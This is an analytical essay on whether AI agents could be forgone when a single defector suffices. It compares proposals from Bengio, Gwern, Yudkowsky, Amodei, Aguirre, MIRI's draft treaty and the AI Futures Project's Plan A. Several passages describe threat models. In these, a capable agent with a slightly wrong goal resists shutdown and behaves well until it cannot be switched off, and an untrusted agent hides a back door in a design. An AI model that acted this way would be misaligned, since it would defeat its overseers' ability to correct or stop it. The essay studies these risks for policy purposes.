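# Forgoing AI Agents When One Defector Is Enough: Coordination, Verification and the Comparison with Alignment

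## What it means to forgo AI agents, and why one defector matters

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Companies already sell agents that write software, analyse data and draft documents, and the leading developers are trying to build general agents that can do almost any task a person can. Some researchers fear that very capable agents could escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. One response is *alignment*, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is very capable. Another is an *avoidance strategy*, which means not building the dangerous agents and getting what benefits we can from other kinds of AI.

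The main objection to avoidance is that it seems to work only if everyone takes part. A single state, company or group that builds the agents anyway could keep the gains for itself and bring the danger back for everyone else.

### Agents and non-agentic AI

OpenAI's Codex is an example of an agent. When a user asks it to fix a bug in a program, Codex reads the files, runs commands, changes the code and checks the change, and the user comes back to finished work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by researchers at OpenAI and three universities, calls this delegation, as opposed to asking for advice.

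*Non-agentic AI* answers, predicts or explains but does not pursue goals in the world. Some authors use the looser term "tool AI". A program that reads a medical scan and returns the probability of cancer is non-agentic. A doctor decides what, if anything, to do about the result.

Many products fall between the two. Johnston and colleagues report that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of turns in Codex and 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, used at least one outside tool, such as a web browser. They caution that tool use is only a rough proxy for agency, but anyone drafting a ban on "agents" would still have to decide where in that range to draw the line.

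### Why the danger lies in agency joined to capability

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for doing without powerful AI agents. It breaks agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has no affordances. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, such as a chess program's preference for winning. A classifier that only reports how likely each label is has no goal-directedness, but it acquires some if its designers make it weigh one label twice as heavily as another.

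They claim that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear. Their reasoning is roughly that developers cannot state a goal without leaving gaps, and even if they could, training might instil a different one. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. The error is harmless in a game, but nearly any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and commands more resources. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal will therefore tend to resist being switched off, and may do best by behaving well until nobody can switch it off. Whether it succeeds depends on how well it plans, hacks and persuades, so a weak agent with bad goals is only a nuisance. A highly capable system with no goals has no reason to resist.

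Bengio and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is, and they think nobody can. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which an experiment should not be run if the harm could be extreme and its probability is unknown. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Bengio also argued that researchers see more deceptive and self-preserving behaviour as systems get better at reasoning and planning.

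Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative called Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that proposes theories to explain data and gives the probability of an answer to a question. They would also use it as a guardrail to vet the actions of agents that others build. Two limits of the idea matter for defection. Removing the system's goals does not prevent misuse, since a person could still ask it how to make a weapon. A non-agentic system can also be turned into an agent easily. A user asks what an agent pursuing some goal would do next, carries out the answer, feeds in the result and asks again, and a little software can run that loop. Bengio and colleagues describe this route themselves, note that someone could take it inadvertently, and conclude that technical safeguards are not enough without law and international treaties.

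### How much to give up

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three ways of not losing control to *superintelligence*, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People *avoid* the alignment problem if they build no superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build such agents and keep control, but cannot safely get the main benefits from them. For example, they might use the agents only for mathematics, in a locked-down environment. They *solve* it if they build the agents and can safely get those benefits.

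If non-agentic AI, narrow agents or enhanced human minds could supply the main benefits of superintelligence, Carlsmith would count avoiding the problem as a victory. If they could not, he would call the outcome a "costly non-failure", which he thinks people should accept if they must. He worries about whether it can last, because the benefits people would give up include superintelligent help with making the next systems safe and restraining incautious developers.

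Proposals differ widely in what people would have to forgo. A ban on all autonomous agents would take away Codex and also driverless cars, which observe the road and act to reach a destination. The argument from loss of control does not require such a broad ban. Bengio and colleagues think people might safely run a narrow agent whose knowledge and actions are limited to a task such as driving or operating a drug-discovery robot, although they worry that several narrow agents could collude.

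A ban on *highly capable general agents* would still allow those. This is close to the position of Bengio and colleagues, who want nobody to build superintelligent agents without first finding a way to make them safe by design. Developers could meanwhile keep making non-agentic AI more capable, as Bengio and colleagues propose to do.

A halt to *any further advance towards superintelligence* would leave today's agents on the market. It would stop work on more capable general systems whether or not they were agents, including Scientist AI past a certain level of capability.

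The best-developed international agreements, which exist as drafts, aim at a halt on superintelligence. *Verification* is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement without having to trust them. For a halt on superintelligence, inspectors can count chips and look for large training runs, the computations that produce a new model, but they have no comparable way to detect goal-directedness. Someone can also make an agent without a new training run, by looping an existing model's answers back into it. So evidence that states could police a halt on superintelligence is not evidence that they could police a ban on agents.

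### What people already use

By late 2026, a ban on all agents would take away tools that many people use. OpenAI put the weekly users of Codex and its companion ChatGPT Work at more than 35 million in September, against more than 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above a billion US dollars were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Much of the use is still limited. The business-services company Genpact found that 79% of its respondents had agents in production but only 20% used them broadly and consistently, as reported in EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial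 Tracking* (2026). Firms also hesitate to give agents autonomy. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of surveyed firms with agents let them make some changes to live systems without human review, or plan to within a year. That is down from 75% the month before, though so large a change may partly reflect who answered. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attribute any effect on operating profit to AI of any kind, about the same share as in 2025. A halt on superintelligence would leave all these uses in place and forgo only what more capable systems would have brought.

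### The objection, step by step

The gains from building AI agents go mostly to whoever builds them. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would have a present value of around 10 quadrillion US dollars. Even if that figure is far too high, a small fraction of it would be a very large incentive to build. They also expect states to want military advantage.

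A careless company in one country could release a rogue agent that attacks people in every other. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a virus engineered in secret. Friendly AI might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacture would still take months or years, and people would die in the meantime.

Suppose that building brings an actor a gain $B$ and imposes an expected harm $H$ on the world, of which the actor bears a share $s$. A self-interested actor builds whenever $B > sH$, but the world as a whole loses whenever $H > B$. There is therefore a wide range, $sH < B < H$, in which building benefits the builder but leaves the world worse off. Pollution works the same way, except that here one polluter may be enough to cause most of the harm, so the risk to everyone depends on the least cautious actor with the means to build. If nine capable actors hold back and one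 does not, the nine give up their gains and still face most of the danger.

The number of capable actors therefore matters a lot. If ten actors could build the forbidden system, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so despite an agreement, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. With three such actors it is 14%. The 5% is illustrative, and independence is the weakest assumption, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating becomes more likely to cheat, and good inspection should lower every actor's probability at once.

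The comparison with pollution is imperfect because a factory owner can live away from the pollution, but no one could escape human extinction. An actor that believed in the danger would therefore rarely expect to gain from building AI agents, whatever the prize. The likely defector thinks the risk is small, or that it can manage the risk where others could not. Bengio and colleagues describe people who dismiss the risk on intuition, people whose interests bias their judgement, and a few who would welcome the replacement of humanity by AI. Carlsmith draws some hope from the fact that nearly everyone has reason to avoid losing control, so better information or freely shared safety techniques might make an incautious actor careful. The strength of the objection depends on how many capable actors would remain unpersuaded.

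The objection applies to alignment as well as avoidance. On Carlsmith's definitions, a developer can solve the alignment problem for its own systems and still not avert catastrophe, because less careful rivals hold more power or because its safety methods are too slow and expensive for it to keep up with them. Unlike people who have abstained, a developer with safe superintelligence has a very powerful assistant for dealing with a reckless rival, but the virus example suggests that the assistant might not be enough.

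### Who the defector might be

A *defector* is any actor that builds forbidden agents, whether or not it signed an agreement. A *covert* defector hides the work. For example, a government might sign and then run a secret data centre, or a company might train a model without declaring it. Other parties must find the project before they can respond. An *overt* defector builds in the open, perhaps after giving notice that it is leaving the agreement, so the outcome depends on what the others are prepared to do.

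A *hold-out* is a state that never joins the agreement, so it can build AI agents without breaking a promise. It may never do so, but developers who dislike the rules elsewhere may move there. If it does build them, it becomes a defector too, overt or covert. An agreement could fail despite excellent inspections if a hold-out admits no inspectors, or despite severe penalties if a signatory cheats without being caught.

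People who take the objection seriously have given four main answers. Some conclude that restraint will not hold, and would rely on alignment so that whoever builds the agents can build them safely. Others would bind everyone to a long halt, backed by inspection and enforcement. A third group proposes a more modest plan, which is to agree on a temporary slowdown and use the time to make the technology safer. A fourth expects some defectors even under a treaty, and would prepare defences against what they build.

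## The case that someone will build agents whatever others do

People who expect restraint to fail think agents are too valuable for everyone to give up. The essayist Gwern Branwen worked out the economic and technical reasons before today's agents existed. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that one actor's refusal to build would only delay the outcome. Leading developers now use a related argument to explain why they keep building.

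### Why agents would displace tools

Gwern wrote *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* in response to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky proposed building AI that works like Google Maps, which finds the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent would find the route in the same way and then drive it. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky thought they could keep the calculation and leave the action to people. He thought even a very intelligent system used this way would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

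Gwern makes two claims against this. He argues first that agents are more useful because they can act without waiting for anyone. Consider a firm that trades shares by computer, and suppose that each trade takes two seconds, one for the program to choose it and one for a person to approve it. If the firm makes the program ten times faster, a trade still takes 1.1 seconds. However fast the program gets, a trade can never take less than one second, so the firm can at most double its speed. In general, if approval takes a fraction $h$ of the original time and the program becomes $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

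$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k},$$

which is always less than $1/h$.

If a rival drops the person, it takes one second per trade with the original program and is twice as fast as the first firm. If both firms use a program ten times faster, the rival takes 0.1 seconds and is eleven times as fast. With a program a hundred times faster, it is 101 times as fast. The better the AI gets, the further a firm falls behind by keeping a person in the loop, and eventually a firm may do better with a worse AI and no person. But people may then be unable to step in when something goes wrong. Gwern gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted before its staff could find the fault.

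People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later the computer chose most moves, but people still helped a lot by picking among its suggestions. By Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games from around 2007, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He expects the same pressure to rely less on people in war. The US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and by 2019 Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

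Developers are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it, according to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But the pressure does not always take effect quickly. Many firms that use agents still insist on reviewing the changes the agents make to live systems. Gwern says that regulation or fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", although he thinks the pressure will always be there.

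### Why agents might also become more capable

Gwern's second claim is that agents will be better than tools at thinking as well as acting. A tool learns from whatever data people give it, while an agent can choose the data that would teach it most, decide how long to work on each problem, and run experiments.

Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about a degree. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand. If it can choose the temperatures, ten tests are enough, because it can start at 500 degrees and halve the remaining range each time. Gwern cites a result of this kind for a toy problem, in which the number of examples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ falls from roughly $1/\varepsilon$ to roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The Go program AlphaGo is a more practical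 example. It reached about professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that those games did not contain.

He also argues that an agent with enough data to learn when acting is not worthwhile should never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose to only answer questions.

This second claim relies on a very broad definition of "agent". Gwern counts a neural network as taking actions when it decides which part of an image to examine or how long to keep computing. Such a network doesn't have the kind of goals in the world that worry Bengio and colleagues, so developers could get many of these gains without building the agents that a ban would target. Language models also acquired much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, which is how Gwern's tools learn.

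AI that does research is better evidence for his view. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a test of whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published research. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. If so, a developer that gave up research agents would fall behind even at making non-agentic AI.

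A tool might even recommend that its user turn it into an agent. Someone who asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal has one especially powerful resource, the tool itself. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan may therefore be to use the tool as an agent.

### Yudkowsky's argument that restraint only delays

Yudkowsky's argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any cognitive task at least as well as a person. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* he says that people cannot just decide not to build it, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He guesses that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Actors with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power will follow. If all the powerful actors held back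 together, they would only delay the danger.

He also thinks that building a system too weak to be dangerous would not solve the problem, because a less careful laboratory could still build a stronger one six months later. He gave Facebook AI Research as an example. So a developer that succeeds at alignment must still use its system for some "pivotal" task that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned one. To show the scale of the task, he imagines an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, though he says he does not advocate this. An AI that could do it would be very dangerous if its goals were wrong, and he believes that no weaker system would be enough. The developer therefore has to align an extremely powerful system on the first try.

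But Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by the powerful only delays the danger *unless* progress in both computer hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth. In 2022 he saw little sign of cooperation even among the leading actors, since people who openly scorned worries about safety led some of the large laboratories. He has since argued for a worldwide ban, including in his book with Soares. That is consistent with his 2022 position, because someone who thinks voluntary restraint by the leading actors is not enough can either give up on restraint or try to bind everyone.

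### The developers' version

Developers who accept that AI is dangerous have a different reason to keep building. They argue that if they stopped, less careful developers would take the lead.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei applied this reasoning to states. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its rivals were better off accepting the same bargain than competing. Amodei worried about authoritarian governments having powerful AI as well as about accidents, so he saw a danger in letting those governments lead even if they could control what they built.

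In January 2026 Amodei went further, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. If all the companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he could not see how to persuade them to stop when the technology was so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. He thought democracies could at best deny their rivals chips for a few years and use the lead to build more carefully.

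Anthropic applied the same reasoning to itself. Early versions of its safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), but it replaced the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it promises to follow some of those recommendations only if it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

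This argument needs more premises than Gwern's because it is meant to justify building agents as well as to predict that someone will. The careful developer must be able to make its own system safe, and its lead must protect people from the systems that others build. The developer must also not speed up its rivals so much that they have less time to be careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing these premises, which is a reason to check them but does not make them false.

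The physicist Max Tegmark criticises the entente essay in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners. He also expects someone to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides would lose control, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He wants the US and China each to adopt safety standards for their own protection, and then press other countries to follow. Companies could sell any AI that met the standards, including driverless cars, but they could not sell AGI until someone showed how to control it. The two governments would not have to trust each other at the start, but both would have to believe that they could not control AGI, because a government that expected to succeed where its rival would fail would still want to race.

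### If restraint will not hold

Someone who accepts these arguments has to rely on alignment, but one laboratory's safe method will not be enough if careless rivals build agents too. Either the method must be cheap and easy enough for careless developers to adopt, or the careful ones must use their lead to restrain or defend against the rest. Yudkowsky's pivotal task and Amodei's entente are both plans of the second kind, so they still depend on restraint, which the winner of the race imposes on the losers.

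*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets aside a ban on agents because "people are going to make AI agents anyway", and suggests that it might be better to speed agents up. If developers spend years improving systems that only plan and predict, the first person to turn one into an agent will get a very capable agent all at once, whereas agents built earlier will be weaker. On this view, a failed ban could be worse than no ban, at least if developers kept improving non-agentic AI in the meantime, as Bengio and colleagues want them to.

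### From one actor to everyone

These arguments make a strong case that restraint by one company, or even one country, is not enough, but they leave open whether restraint could be enforced on everyone. Gwern describes what firms and armies do when they are free to choose, and a law changes their choices. For instance, he doubts that human pilots still make airliners safer overall. Airlines keep them anyway, largely because regulators require it, and no airline loses business to competitors by obeying a rule that binds them all. However, a pilotless airliner would be much harder to hide than a secret AI project, and no world regulator has the power over states that aviation regulators have over airlines.

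What the rule forbids also matters. Gwern's trading firm gains from ordinary agents, so a ban on all agents would tempt a vast number of firms to cheat. A halt on superintelligence would let the firm keep its trading program, and only the few actors able to build the most advanced systems could break the halt. The narrower rule does less to answer his point about research, because permitted agents could help a defector build forbidden ones.

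Amodei's claim that there is no way to enforce a halt is about current institutions, and his own strategy somewhat weakens it. If democracies can hold back their rivals for years by controlling chips, they have a means of enforcement, though it only delays rivals and does not bind the democracies themselves. By September 2026 he was calling for a slower pace and an attempt at global coordination. He still opposes a pause by the US alone but would back a verifiable global pause that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He considers the chance of China joining "very low" but says "we should try" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*).

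Elon Musk, whose company xAI joined the race late, has said that AI development would happen with or without him. He may well be right, but every other developer can say the same and cite Musk as part of the evidence. Each developer is taking the others' behaviour as fixed, so even if all their predictions are true, we cannot infer from them what the developers would do under a rule that bound them all. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, which suggests that some developers would prefer a slower race if the others slowed too. However, an endorsement commits them to little, and a rival can see the offer very differently. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026) reports that the state-backed Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China.

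## The case for an international halt or slowdown

If each developer builds because it expects the others to build, a rule that binds them all removes that reason. Several groups have proposed such a rule. They disagree about what it should forbid and for how long, but none of them thinks a few careful actors can achieve much by abstaining on their own.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses the term *capability restraint* for deliberately slowing or steering AI development for the sake of safety. An actor can do this alone by dropping out of the race or, if it is ahead, by "burning" its lead, which means working on safety until its rivals catch up. But a lead may last only months, and the actors who stay in the race still pose the danger. Within one country, a government can make every company slow down at once, much as it makes every airline meet the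 same safety standards. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about this too, but more hopeful than he is about restraint between countries, which is much harder because no government has authority over both the US and China.

### Making restraint cheaper

Bengio and colleagues compare the race to build powerful AI with the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the US and the Soviet Union each risked a nuclear war that both would have lost. They conclude that global coordination is the only way out of such a situation.

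They hope that non-agentic AI would make coordination easier. If Scientist AI could supply many of the benefits people want from AI, such as new medicines, countries would give up less by forgoing agents. A self-interested actor builds agents when $B > sH$. Suppose agents are worth 100 to a country and non-agentic AI is worth 80. A country with neither would gain 100 from agents, but a country that already has non-agentic AI would gain only another 20. Because $B$ is lower for the second country, a smaller share $s$ of the harm is enough to deter it.

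Better non-agentic AI gives a potential defector less reason to build agents. This holds well for medicine, where a country benefits from a cure whether or not its rival has a better one. It holds less well for military power, because a small advantage over a rival may decide a war. Better non-agentic AI also makes agents easier to build, since a user can turn it into an agent with a little software.

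Bengio and colleagues do not expect any treaty to eliminate the risk, and they think people may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend against a rogue one. They would use Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own, to find out whether such an agent is possible and, if so, how to build it, because an untrusted agent might hide a back door in the design. Avoiding agents would then gain time for alignment.

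### Barring a combination of traits

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes something closer to a ban on dangerous agents. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A driverless car is autonomous but narrow. A very capable system that only answers questions is general but passive, and a limited personal assistant is general and autonomous but weak. He would let developers build all of these and reserve the strictest rules for systems with all three traits.

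These traits are hard to measure, so for superintelligence Aguirre would limit computation, which is easier to count. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. He would cap the total computation behind any AI output at $10^{27}$ FLOP and the speed at which a system runs at $10^{20}$ FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip, performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so the speed cap equals the full output of about 100,000 of them. Running together, they would take nearly four months to reach the cap on total computation. Developers would have to report any model above $10^{25}$ FLOP, or above $10^{18}$ FLOP per second, which is the full output of about 1,000 H100s.

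Aguirre accepts that these caps are unlikely to prevent AGI unless governments set them quite low, and that they may have to fall as algorithms improve. For AGI he relies first on liability. Normally a victim must show that a company was at fault. Under *strict* liability the company must pay for the harm however careful it was, and if liability is also *joint and several*, the victim can recover the full amount from any of the parties responsible. Aguirre wants both for systems that combine the three traits, and in some cases personal criminal liability too. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it can guarantee the system is safe and controllable. Judges could also order a company to stop training or running a system that endangers the public. Later, regulators would issue licences and require safety guarantees for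 the most capable systems before development began.

Legislators could clarify liability quickly, without waiting for detailed technical standards. But liability deters only defectors who expect a court to make them pay. A company that is sure its system is safe does not expect to pay, and a government running a secret military project has little to fear from a lawsuit. Aguirre himself says that liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks to the public.

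He therefore relies on the caps against states, but he concedes that at least the US and China must each first decide independently not to build superintelligence. An agreement can then assure each country that the other is keeping to its decision, but it cannot make that decision for them.

Carlsmith likes the idea of steering AI as well as stopping it, but suspects that if people gave up this combination of traits, they would lose more benefits than Aguirre hopes.

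### A worldwide halt

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They conclude that a halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the US and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

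The US and China would lead the agreement, because they have most of the leading developers and enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would act by consensus and could later admit others. Each Council member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. Other states would have a reason to join, because countries in the agreement would sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment only to each other. States that stayed out might also face sanctions.

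The draft sets its limits by the size of the computation. An *H100-equivalent* is a unit of computing power equal to one H100 chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training with less than $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Training with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and driverless cars |
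| Further training of an existing model with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared sites open to inspectors |

The ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, and some developers had already exceeded it by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model with about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same compute. The separate limit on existing models mainly concerns *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Governments cannot recall these models, but they can stop people from making large changes to them.

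The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. The largest permitted private cluster, sixteen H100s, would take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to perform $10^{24}$, where the ban begins. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 US dollars in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Countries would have 120 days to declare all larger clusters. Some owners would have to move their chips to a monitored data centre, but they would still own them and could use them remotely to run existing models.

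Limits on compute are not enough if algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After a little over four years at that rate, a model that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP to train today would take less than $10^{22}$, and its developer would not need anyone's approval. A single invention can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

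They would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict research on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run over many small sites that inspectors might miss. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop AI from advancing through better algorithms once compute is capped.

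The agreement would have no end date. Possible conditions for lifting it include several years of success in alignment research and a consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. But nobody knows how hard alignment is, so they want governments to prepare for one lasting decades, which leaders could always end early. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and the others could still act against it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

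The draft allows people to run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can do a substantial share of that research, governments must also control how people use them, which is harder and more intrusive than controlling how developers train them. If Amodei is right that AI is now the main reason for faster progress, models have reached that point, and a halt agreed today would have to restrict some uses of existing agents. Otherwise, a defector could use those agents to do much of its AI research.

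### A slowdown with a deadline

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040*, a plan for a slowdown. It presents "Plan A" as a year-by-year story in which the US government makes wise choices and other countries behave as the group thinks they really would. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

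The blog Planned Obsolescence describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal that lets the US and China each take the time needed to make their systems safe without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In the scenario, the US proposes a joint regime as AI progress starts to get out of hand. China agrees because it has similar fears, and because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both can audit.

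Companies then keep training better models, but only up to a ceiling on capability. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI roughly matches the best human experts, and set vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. They allow superintelligence only once alignment is solved, around 2040 in the story. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the pause can continue if this takes longer.

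Plan A forgoes much less than the MIRI draft. In Kokotajlo's account, the economy roughly doubles every year even during the slowdown. This extends Bengio and colleagues' incentive argument, because countries that keep the deal get most of the benefits of very capable agents as well as those of non-agentic AI. But Plan A uses restraint to gain time for alignment and ultimately depends on alignment succeeding, so it is hardly an avoidance strategy.

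The authors want the deal to achieve its aim within a decade or two, and Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons. First, deals collapse. The main nuclear arms treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Second, each side may have hidden a small share of its chips, and the authors calculate that a secret project using them could become decisive after somewhat more than a decade. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving. Eventually someone could train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns, and inspectors could no longer find every machine that mattered. Governments could slow this trend with modest measures, but stopping it might take authoritarian measures or a general slowdown of the economy.

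Alexander adds that safe superintelligence might reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. As alignment research makes AI safer, these other dangers become a larger share of the total risk, and at some point further delay does more harm than good.

Carlsmith gives rough numbers for this trade-off. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance each year that a catastrophe unrelated to AI destroys civilisation, and that safe superintelligence would end both risks. For someone who cares mainly about civilisation's long-term survival, another year of delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the reduction has to be about 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would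 easily pass this test, but is less sure about later decades.

On this reasoning, the decision depends on both how high the risk is and how fast it is falling. If the risk were still 5% but further research had stopped reducing it, waiting would have drawbacks and no benefit. This is a problem for anyone who would end a halt only when experts agree that superintelligence is safe, since the experts might never agree.

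Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Even if they did, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, according to 80,000 Hours. He prefers the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Where the halt and the slowdown part

The biggest disagreement is about whether AI can help solve alignment. Scher and colleagues fear that the first human-level systems will be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones will be too dangerous to rely on. They call counting on such help an irresponsible gamble. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. He thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, might do it in a few years. If he is right, halting AI at today's level would give up the best means of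 ending the halt safely. If Scher and colleagues are right, Plan A would bring the world close to superintelligence with no reliable way to make the last step safe.

If a halt collapsed, countries would resume the race from roughly the level of AI at which they had stopped, whereas if Plan A collapsed in the late 2030s, they would resume it with expert-level AI and far more chips. Kokotajlo thinks there might be ten or even a hundred times as much compute by then, so he wants the two countries to arrange in advance to destroy the data centres built under the deal if it breaks down. A halt is safer if the agreement is likely to fail early. Plan A is better if the agreement will hold for about fifteen years and then fail whatever anyone does, because Plan A may have achieved its purpose by then.

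The MIRI draft and Plan A take opposite approaches to publishing research. The MIRI draft would make sharing forbidden research a violation, while Plan A would require developers to publish how they train their models so that outsiders could spot unsafe methods or hidden biases. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic objects that AI has advanced mostly because researchers gave their discoveries away, and that publication would eventually give everyone an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Plan A's defenders reply that it also tries to slow algorithmic progress, and Kokotajlo says that restricting what researchers may discuss would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

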